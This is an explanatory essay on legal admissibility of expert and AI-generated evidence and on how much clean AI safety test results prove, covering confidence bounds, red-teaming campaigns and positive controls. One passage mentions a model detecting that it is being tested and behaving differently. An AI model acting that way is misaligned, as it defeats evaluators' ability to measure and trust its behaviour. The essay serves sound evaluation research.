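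The last of the three decisions, *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), concerned a minivan tyre that blew out in Alabama and killed a passenger. The family's expert examined the tyre by sight and touch. He reasoned that a tyre ruined by under-inflation or overloading should show at least two of four signs, and that if it did not, a defect was probably to blame. The tyre was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures and showed some of the four signs, but the expert judged those signs too faint to count. The Supreme Court again upheld exclusion, and it extended gatekeeping to all expert testimony, including opinions based on skill and experience. Judges may choose whichever Daubert factors suit the subject, but experts must be as rigorous in court as specialists are in their ordinary work. Red-team testers, who depend heavily on skill, therefore cannot avoid scrutiny by saying that their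 work is not science.

### What Rule 702 requires now

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in its present form since December 2023, codifies these decisions. The side offering an expert must show the judge that four things are more likely than not: the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

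The Supreme Court held in 1987 that the preponderance-of-the-evidence standard applies to such preliminary rulings. But Rule 702 did not state that standard, and many courts treated the rule's requirements as questions of how much weight the jury should give the testimony, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules. A judge who thought an expert had too little data might admit the opinion anyway and leave the jury to discount it. The 2023 amendment was meant to end that practice. In May 2026 the committee proposed adding the same standard to Rule 104(a), which covers preliminary rulings in general.

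A judge applying Rule 702 decides whether the method is probably reliable, not whether the conclusion is probably true. The standard for admission is the same in civil and criminal trials, even though a jury must be convinced beyond a reasonable doubt to convict. So a developer whose evaluation survives a Rule 702 challenge can present it to a jury, but the ruling does little to establish that the evaluation's conclusion is true.

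An expert opinion could probably meet each requirement taken separately and still probably fail at least one of them, as can happen with the elements of a lawsuit. The risk is smaller than it looks, because an expert who is careful about one requirement tends to be careful about the others.

### AI output offered without an expert

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so it does not cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. The committee's example is a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, argues in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

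The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same material would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said members did not know whether they should ultimately approve the rule.

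Two hearings and more than 70 written comments followed. The most common complaint was that "machine-generated" covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that, read literally, the term includes any computer printout. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead.

Other critics doubted that the rule was necessary. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department believed Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and the draft addressed speculative future needs. One witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that they had found no case in which a party had tried to offer a generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that the problem was already occurring, especially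 in criminal cases. The two views may be compatible, because the witness's finding covered only generative AI, which excludes facial recognition and similar tools.

Some commenters also feared that the rule would invite parties to dispense with human experts. Roth replied that the existing rules already let them do so, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That seems right, since the rule would add a reliability test to evidence that courts now admit without one, making it harder to use. But the rule might also make the practice seem more legitimate.

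The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. The new version applies to "artificial intelligence", requires reasonable notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. The narrower term may still be too broad, because its definition, from a 2020 statute, includes a good deal of ordinary software: it covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives.

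The explanatory note that accompanies the redraft is the most detailed guidance so far on how a federal judge might examine an AI system. The judge would consider whether the training data represents the population involved in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. The judge would also consider whether there are records that would let someone reproduce or audit the output, whether evaluators unconnected with the developer have tested the system, and whether the opposing side can get access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, but an expert could overcome the objection by describing the training and proving a low error rate.

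On 7 May the committee decided to wait for technical experts to examine the redraft before seeking another round of comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version of the rule was now more than three years from taking effect.

The committee met in Boston on 15 October. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), describes the meeting's purpose as deciding whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes are necessary and how to make them workable. LCJ also pointed out that once AI output reaches the jury without an expert, there is nobody to cross-examine, a problem that gatekeeping cannot solve. The redraft's note acknowledges this and suggests warning jurors that a machine's output can be wrong. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that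 officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

Bellin would instead close the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Hearsay is what another person told a witness outside court, and witnesses generally may not repeat it. Courts would then use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which AI evidence to admit. The committee had set hearsay aside, reasoning that its remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with a machine. That argument isn't conclusive, since courts already use the exceptions to admit some statements by people who have died and can't be cross-examined either.

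The deepfake rule, draft Rule 901(c), concerns authenticity, meaning whether an item is what it is claimed to be. At present a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the item genuine. Under the draft, if a challenger produced evidence of AI fabrication, the other side would have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Such disputes appear to be uncommon. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, 15 of the 931 judges who responded had seen a litigant challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed. It also reports that OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, told the October meeting she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in future. If she is right, courts will depend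 more on records of how a file was created, whether it is a video or a developer's test transcript.

### Evidence from an AI and evidence about an AI

Draft Rule 707 concerns AI output that a party uses to prove something other than how the AI behaves, such as whose face appears in a video. A safety evaluation is evidence about the AI system itself. An expert normally explains to the jury how the developer ran the test and what the results mean, so Rule 702 governs the evaluation whether or not Rule 707 is adopted. The model's answers to the 520 prompts are the facts the expert studied, not expert opinions.

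The two kinds of evidence overlap when a second AI model scores the answers, which is now common. An expert who relies on those scores must show under Rule 702 that the scoring is reliable. Rule 707 was meant to stop a developer from avoiding that requirement by presenting the scores through an employee who had only run the scoring program.

### Admissibility in other countries

No statute requires expert evidence in English criminal courts to pass a reliability test, although several notorious cases have prompted calls for one. In 1999 a jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician, Roy Meadow, had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. That figure came from squaring 1 in 8,543, the estimated chance of one such death. Squaring is valid only if the deaths are independent, and a shared genetic or environmental cause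 could easily make a second death more likely. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results, but it said the statistic would probably have been reason enough.

In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a statutory test for expert opinion in criminal trials. A judge would admit an opinion only if it was soundly based and no stronger than its grounds justified. The government declined to legislate, citing uncertainty over the costs. Instead, a 2014 practice direction gave judges much of the proposed test as guidance, listing factors such as the quality of the data, the validity of the methods and whether the expert had allowed for their margin of uncertainty. In civil cases, judges control expert evidence mainly by deciding whether a party may call an expert and whether both sides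 must share one.

In Canada, *R. v. Mohan* (1994) set four conditions for admitting expert evidence: it must be relevant and necessary, no other rule may exclude it, and the expert must be properly qualified. The defendant, a paediatrician accused of sexually assaulting patients, wanted a psychiatrist to testify that he did not fit the profile of people who commit such crimes. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the decision to exclude the testimony because nothing showed that the profile was reliable. Canadian courts scrutinize novel science more closely and have borrowed the Daubert factors to do so.

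*White Burgess v. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015) bears more directly on AI companies, whose own staff run most of their evaluations. Shareholders had sued their company's former auditors, who objected that the shareholders' expert belonged to the firm whose work had prompted the lawsuit. The Supreme Court of Canada held that experts must be able and willing to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence, and that a judge should exclude one who is not. But this requirement is easy to meet. A relationship with one side does not disqualify an expert by itself, and the court allowed this expert to testify. Judges must still weigh the benefits of the evidence against its risks, and partiality can count at that stage. An in-house safety researcher would probably meet the initial requirement in Canada, then face questions about independence that affect how much weight the evidence receives.

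*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported on 3 November that Ontario's Civil Rules Committee had also drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text due that month.

Australian law is the least demanding of the three. Section 79 of the Evidence Act 1995, which several states have copied, admits an opinion if the witness has specialised knowledge from training, study or experience and the opinion is wholly or substantially based on it. The section does not mention reliability, and in *R v Tang* (2006) a New South Wales appeals court warned judges against adding it as a requirement. Judges can exclude evidence if its value is less than the risk of unfair prejudice, but in *IMM v The Queen* (2016) the High Court held that they must estimate that value on the assumption that the jury will accept the evidence. An Australian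 judge therefore has less power than an American one to keep out a qualified expert with a doubtful method. The judge can still require experts to explain how their knowledge led to the opinion, which partly makes up for the lack of a reliability test.

Courts in Germany and France usually choose the expert themselves. The parties can object that the expert is biased or ask for a further report, and the judge is free to reject the conclusions. Ordinary civil cases have no jury, so there is less reason to exclude weak evidence beforehand, because the judge who would screen it also weighs it. Having the court appoint the expert reduces the problem of hired experts who say whatever helps their side. But the outcome then depends heavily on whom the court picks, and a judge without technical training may find it hard to disagree with the only expert in the case. Finding an independent expert is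 also difficult for frontier AI, because many of the people who know the systems best have worked for the companies that build them.

### How gatekeeping worked for forensic science

Forensic science shows a weakness in these rules, because American courts admitted some of its methods for decades before anyone measured how often they were wrong. In 2004 FBI examiners matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A court-appointed examiner for the defence agreed. Spanish police then traced the print to another man.

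Five years later the National Research Council, an arm of the U.S. National Academies, reviewed the whole field of forensic science and concluded that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The council recommended an independent federal agency for the field, which Congress has never created.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) went further in 2016 and set out two conditions for adequate proof. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a measured error rate that suits its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner in the case was capable of using it properly, did so, and reported the result without exaggeration. PCAST matched these conditions to Rule 702's requirements that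 methods be reliable and reliably applied.

Many forensic methods depend on an examiner's judgement, so nobody can check them by inspecting a procedure. PCAST recommended testing them with black-box studies, in which researchers give many examiners many samples whose true source the researchers know, and count the mistakes. In PCAST's view, experience, professional certificates and agreement among practitioners cannot replace such studies, because examiners who make the same mistake will agree with one another.

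PCAST found two properly designed studies of fingerprint comparison. In one, by the FBI, examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people. In the other, by the Miami-Dade police, examiners did so in 42 of 995.

| Study | False matches | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
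| Miami-Dade | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without likely clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

The upper limits come from the same kind of calculation that gave a limit of about one in 174 for zero failures in 520 prompts. PCAST judged fingerprint comparison foundationally valid, but thought the error rate was substantial and probably higher than many jurors would expect, so it wanted examiners to disclose the rate. Excluding clerical errors shows how well examiners compare prints, but those errors still matter to a defendant because they can also lead a laboratory to report the wrong answer.

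Other methods did worse. Firearms examiners claim they can tell whether a bullet came from a particular gun, but PCAST found only one suitable study, which reported a false match rate of about 1 in 66. PCAST said it needed at least one more such study before it would call the method valid. It considered bite-mark comparison so far from valid that it advised against spending much money on trying to make it valid.

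The report changed courtroom practice less than PCAST had hoped. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said that the Justice Department would not adopt its recommendations on admissibility, and prosecutors and firearms examiners argued that PCAST had ignored relevant research by accepting only one kind of study. Most judges kept admitting fingerprint and firearms evidence, often by citing earlier decisions that had admitted it, though some limited what examiners could say. In the strongest ruling, *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held by four votes to three that an examiner should not have told jurors that bullets came from the defendant's gun, but could have said that the marks were consistent with it. The official note to the 2023 version of Rule 702 similarly advises forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty when their method is subjective.

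Daubert has protected civil defendants more than criminal defendants. The law professor Michael Risinger compared reported rulings in 2000 and found that companies usually succeeded in challenging plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost always failed in challenging the prosecution's. This is partly because a drug company can pay its own scientists to look for flaws in a study, and most criminal defendants cannot. A judge who relies on the parties to expose weak evidence will screen it poorly when only one side can afford to do so. A court's decision to admit a method is therefore weak evidence that the method works, and a long record of admission may add very little.

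### DNA software and access to source code

A crime-scene sample often contains DNA from several people, in quantities too small or mixtures too complex for an analyst to separate by eye. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix model the possible combinations and calculate a likelihood ratio. Here, that is the probability of the data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of the data if the suspect did not. Defendants have asked to examine the source code, and the companies have resisted, arguing that it is a trade secret.

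Courts have disagreed about whether defendants should get access to a program's code. A California appeals court refused access to TrueAllele's code in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015) because the defendant had not shown that access was necessary to test the program's reliability. A New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of the same program's code in *State v. Pickett* (2021), under a confidentiality order, so that the defence could challenge the evidence before the judge decided whether to admit it.

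Developers argue that validation tests on samples of known origin show whether a program works, and that reading the code does not. Defendants reply that tests cover only some conditions and can miss faults that appear in others. The history of the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program written by New York City's medical examiner, gives the defendants some support. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the city to hand over the program's code, and a defence expert found a function that discarded some of the data in certain cases. The laboratory had not described this function in its published account, but maintained that the effect was minor.

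Testing may validate software for some uses but not others, and in *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) the parties disagreed about whether it covered the way the DNA software STRmix had been used. STRmix calculated that the DNA on a gun was about 49 million times more likely if the defendant had contributed to it than if he had not. He would have supplied only about 7 percent of the DNA in a mixture from three people. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had considered such software adequately tested only when the person in question supplied at least 20 percent. The trial judge excluded the result, but the appeals court reversed, citing later studies and the software's wide acceptance.

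Reading the source code would reveal less about a language model than about a DNA program, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that no reviewer can read line by line. An opposing expert would learn more by running the model. The note to the redrafted Rule 707 is a step towards this, since it includes the question of whether opponents and independent evaluators have access to the system, for instance through research licences.

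### The Horizon convictions and the presumption that computers work

England once required a party offering a computer record in a criminal trial to prove that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission criticised that requirement as impractical in 1997, and Parliament repealed it with effect from 2000. Judges then applied an older presumption that machines are working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption saves time when a device is reliable, but a defendant needs evidence of a fault to displace it, and the company that runs the computer usually holds that evidence.

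In the same period, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the local manager responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon data between 1999 and 2015, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant over an apparent shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon.

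In December 2019, in a civil lawsuit that 555 claimants brought against the Post Office, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, that the original version of the system was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts from a distance. Fujitsu had kept records of known errors all along. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with the system. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

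The presumption allowed the Post Office to win cases without showing that Horizon worked, and each conviction made the system look more dependable to the next court. Poor disclosure also contributed to the convictions by denying defendants the evidence to rebut the presumption.

The 2024 statute did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat material produced by software. Several computer scientists and lawyers had already proposed that a party relying on such material should disclose the system's known faults, its security standards and the results of its audits. It is difficult to write a rule that would have applied to Horizon without requiring prosecutors to prove that every breath-testing device and text message is reliable. American rulemakers had much the same difficulty with the word "machine".

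## How much a clean test result proves

If a judge lets jurors hear about the 520 prompts, the jurors must still decide how much weight to give that evidence. They can do this partly with arithmetic that doctors have used for decades to interpret operations and drug trials in which nothing went wrong.

### The highest harm rate that fits the result

Suppose each prompt has the same probability p of producing harmful output, independently of the others. The probability that all 520 outputs are harmless is then (1 − p)^520. If p is 1 percent, a clean result has a probability of only about 0.5 percent. If p is 0.01 percent, the probability is about 95 percent.

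The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have a probability of 5 percent:

(1 − p)^520 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057

This bound is 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. The rule of three approximates the bound after n clean trials as 3/n, which gives 0.58 percent for 520 prompts. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials.

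Drug companies also calculate the bound for subgroups such as older patients, and AI developers could do the same for types of harm. If only 20 of the 520 prompts concern biological weapons, a clean result on those 20 gives an upper bound of about 14 percent. A reader who sees only the total of 520 can't tell how little the developer tested the most serious category.

The exact formula is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which also works when some outputs are harmful. One harmful output in 520 would have raised the bound to 0.91 percent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, which reserves half of the 5 percent for errors in the other direction and gives 0.71 percent, or one in 141, for the clean result. Either version is legitimate, but a developer should state which one it used.

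A 95 percent confidence bound of 0.57 percent means that if the true rate were 0.57 percent or higher, at most 5 percent of such tests would come out clean. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent probability that the true rate is below 0.57 percent. To calculate that probability, a reviewer has to start with some belief about the rate, and the choice of belief matters most when nothing has gone wrong. After 520 clean prompts, two standard starting beliefs, both meant to express ignorance, give average estimates of one in 522 and one in 1,042. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends including real information in the starting belief. For an AI model, that could include the harm rates of similar earlier models.

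### How far the result should change a reviewer's mind

A reviewer who wants to know how much to learn from the test can compare two probabilities: that of a clean result if the model is unsafe, and that of a clean result if it is safe. Let p1 be the harm rate of an unsafe model and p0 that of a safe one. The likelihood ratio for n clean prompts is:

(1 − p1)^n / (1 − p0)^n = [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n

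Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio near 0 means a clean result is strong evidence of safety, and a ratio of 1 means it is no evidence.

Kaur sets the safe rate at half the unsafe rate, because a 50 percent reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. On that assumption, a reviewer who began with even odds would draw these conclusions from the 520 prompts:

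| Unsafe rate | Safe rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.073 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.974 | 49% |

The ratio approaches 1 as harm gets rarer because both kinds of model almost always pass. At a rate of 1 percent, an unsafe model would produce an average of 5.2 harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing none is informative. At 0.01 percent, it would produce an average of 0.05, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from seeing none.

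In Kaur's formula, the highest likelihood ratio that justifies release is 1 divided by the product of the loss ratio and the starting odds. If the loss ratio is 100 and the starting odds are even, the likelihood ratio can be no higher than 0.01. At an unsafe rate of 1 percent, reaching that level takes 915 clean prompts, so 520 are too few.

A reviewer who thought beforehand that the model had a 10 percent chance of being unsafe would need 478 clean prompts to approve the release, while one who thought the chance was 90 percent would need 1,351. Two reviewers could therefore agree about the test and the stakes but still disagree about the release. They should at least write down their estimates before they see the result.

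### How many prompts each claim needs

Kaur calculated how many clean prompts a developer would need for several kinds of claim. In this table, a "tenfold shift" means the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a tenth of their earlier value.

| What the clean result would support | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold shift towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
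| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Tenfold shift | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold shift | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If harm is ten times rarer, the developer needs about ten times as many prompts. Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as a practical ceiling. A clean result on that many prompts cannot produce even a twofold shift if the harm rate is below about one in 70,000. The ceiling is a guess about budgets, and cheap automated scoring could raise it, but writing 100,000 truly independent prompts may be harder than paying to run them.

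False certification here means that a model passes the test even though its harm rate is the one in the column heading. The probability of this is (1 − p)^n, where p is the harm rate and n is the number of prompts. A model that gives a harmful output once in every 1,000 prompts would still have a 59 percent chance of passing the 520-prompt test.

The 59 percent is the chance that an unsafe model passes, not the share of passing models that are unsafe. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, of which 10 are unsafe, with a harm rate of 0.1 percent, and 90 are safe, with half that rate. About six of the unsafe models would pass, along with about 69 of the safe ones. The unsafe share would fall only from 10 percent of the models tested to about 8 percent of those that passed, and the regulator would have held back about 21 safe models.

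Lengthening a test that allows no failures makes the second problem worse. With 2,995 prompts, unsafe models would pass only 5 percent of the time, but a model with half their harm rate would pass only 22 percent of the time. A regulator that wants few errors of both kinds needs an even longer test that allows a few failures.

### What if a safe model almost never causes harm?

The assumption that a safe model is half as harmful as an unsafe one makes safety hard to show, because the two kinds of model behave so similarly. It suits a claim that a new model is better than the last one. It suits a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability less well, since a model without the ability should succeed almost never. The bottom row of the previous table, recalculated for other safe rates, changes as follows:

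| Safe rate as a share of the unsafe rate | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 459 | 4,603 | 46,050 |
| One-hundredth | 463 | 4,650 | 46,515 |
| One-half | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| Nine-tenths | 4,562 | 46,008 | 460,474 |

Setting the safe rate at or near zero roughly halves the number of prompts needed. For a test of fixed size, it roughly squares the factor by which a clean result reduces the odds that the model is unsafe. With an unsafe rate of 1 percent and a safe rate of zero, a clean result on the 520 prompts reduces a 50 percent probability that the model is unsafe to about 0.5 percent, instead of 7 percent. That meets the 1 percent limit for a loss ratio of 100. With an unsafe rate of 0.01 percent, the probability stays at about 49 percent with either safe rate.

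So the outcome for common harms can depend on Kaur's assumption, and a developer should justify the safe rate it uses. For rare harms, 520 prompts are too few at any safe rate.

Using a single unsafe rate is also a simplification, since real models could have any harm rate. If "unsafe" means 1 percent or more, the calculation is cautious, because the test would catch worse models more easily. The rate also depends on what the scorer counts as harmful. A stricter scorer that flags borderline answers will count more answers as harmful, which makes a clean result more informative. But that result is mainly evidence about borderline answers, which may have little to do with catastrophic ones.

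### Eight public test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, which range from 250 prompts (XSTest) to 2,100 (a subset of SafetyBench). Seven of them have at least 299 prompts, enough that a model with a harm rate of 1 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing. None is large enough to meet that limit for a harm rate of 0.1 percent. A model with that rate would have a 73 percent chance of passing StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and a 12 percent chance of passing the SafetyBench subset.

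Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than showing that a single model's harm rate is below some limit. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a developer would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. AdvBench's 520 prompts would give a 23 percent chance, and even the SafetyBench subset would give only 59 percent. A developer might therefore have good evidence that its model's harm rate is low without having good evidence that the rate has fallen.

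Kaur's audit used only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed the harm rates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and check for needless refusals, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The results show what tests of those sizes could prove, but they do not rank the suites by quality.

Published reports may be a bigger problem than the test suites. In nine documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave exact counts of both failures and trials. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

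### Prompts that resemble one another

All of these numbers are valid only if the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one request for bomb instructions, it will probably refuse nine paraphrases of it. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of prompts by the design effect to get the effective sample size. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template.

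Suppose the 520 prompts come in families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, and the effective sample size is about 274. With families of 25, it falls to about 153. Under the rule of three, these smaller samples would raise the upper bound from 0.57 percent to 1.1 or 2.0 percent. Kaur cautions that this is only a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly. The beta-binomial model, one standard way to do that, gives bounds of about 0.8 and 1.2 percent. The rough method overstates the increase in this case, but under either method the developer has weaker evidence than 520 independent prompts would provide.

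Anthropic released Claude 2 in 2023, and Gizmodo reported at the time that it had given a harmful response in four cases out of 328 harmful prompts. If the prompts are the independent units, the 95 percent interval for the share of prompts that lead to harm runs from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever any of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 responses could have been harmful, or 0.2 to 1.2 percent. The rate per response is the one that matters to users, and nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

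Developers still repeat scenarios because doing so shows how a model responds to a persistent attacker. Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that an automated attacker had tried 54 scenarios 200 times each against Claude Haiku 5.5, and that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded on coding or computer-use tasks. For predicting results in new scenarios, however, those 10,800 attempts are equivalent to far fewer independent trials. If the correlation within each scenario were 0.1, the equivalent number would be about 517.

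### A test unlike real use

In an election test reported on the same page, Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote. The exact upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99 percent. In a second test, another AI model played a user who tried over several messages to get Claude to break the same rules. Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately throughout 99 percent of those conversations through Anthropic's developer service and 98 percent on claude.ai.

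The results are compatible because a conversation gives the user more chances than a single request. But someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model failed on election rules less than 1 percent of the time, which is too optimistic for longer conversations.

A clean result puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for inputs like those in the test. Extending that bound to other inputs requires a further assumption. Suppose 1 percent of real requests are of a kind missing from the 520 prompts, and the model gives harmful answers to half of them. Those requests alone would add 0.5 percentage points to the overall harm rate, nearly as much as the upper bound from the test.

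Kaur measured how closely prompts from AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. On a scale where higher means more alike, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the real questions. This shows that the suites do not represent ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. It matters more whether they resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

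### Whether the test could have found the harm

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. In AI testing, the best way to find out how thoroughly the testers looked is to run the same test on a positive control, a system they already know has the dangerous property.

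In the running example, the developer could give the same 520 prompts to a control, a version of the model without safety training. If the scoring program reports no harmful output from the control either, something is wrong with the prompts or the program, and the original clean result is worthless as evidence. Suppose instead that human readers find 400 harmful answers from the control and the program catches only 200. If the program misses the same share of the new model's harmful answers, the upper bound doubles to about 1.15 percent.

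Kaur notes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Even a good control may make a test look more sensitive than it is if the new model detects that it is being tested and the control does not. Sensitivity can also vary with the severity of the danger. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) shows mathematically that evaluators will underestimate what a model can do if their tests are weak at the most severe levels.

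Controls matter even more in red-teaming, where a single attempt can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign of attacks that would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A developer would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get equally strong evidence about a harm rate of 0.1 percent. But if the campaign would also break 85 percent of safe models, five failed campaigns would provide slightly less evidence than one failure of the original campaign. Interpreting a failed attack therefore requires the attack's success rate against safe models as well as the usual "attack success rate."

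These figures are hypothetical, and the success rate against safe models is hard to measure because testers need a model they already know to be safe. Testers also have to count a campaign of several hundred prompts as one trial, because each attempt builds on the ones before it.

Finding harm is easier to interpret than failing to find it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a dangerous task proves a model has the ability, so evaluations establish a minimum level of capability. A single harmful output is less decisive when the claim is about a rate. If an unsafe model averages 5.2 harmful outputs in 520 prompts and a safe one averages 2.6, finding only one in 520 prompts is evidence that the model is safe.

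Nazeri and colleagues have a method for finding harmful answers too rare to turn up by chance. A language model writes its answer one short piece of text at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Their algorithm searches for harmful continuations of a chosen prompt and adds up the probabilities the model gives them. The true probability of a harmful answer to that prompt is at least this total. The method can prove that a danger exists even when ordinary sampling finds nothing, but it cannot prove that a model is safe, because the search may miss other harmful answers.

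### Stopping early and trying again

A developer can use fewer prompts by running a sequential probability ratio test, which updates the likelihood ratio after each prompt and stops once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate that the test needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the model lacks the ability.

In a test with an unsafe rate of 1 percent, a safe rate of 0.5 percent and a 5 percent limit on each kind of error, the ratio starts at 1. Each harmless output multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, which lowers it slightly, and each harmful output doubles it. The developer declares the model safe if the ratio falls to about 0.05 and unsafe if it rises to 19. If every output is harmless, the test ends after 585 prompts. Each harmful output would add about 138 more.

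The method is valid because the developer fixes the stopping limits in advance. Otherwise, a developer could keep testing new sets of prompts until one came out clean. If a model's true harm rate is 0.57 percent, each fresh set of 520 prompts has a 5 percent chance of coming out clean. A developer that tried 14 sets would have about an even chance of getting at least one clean result to publish.

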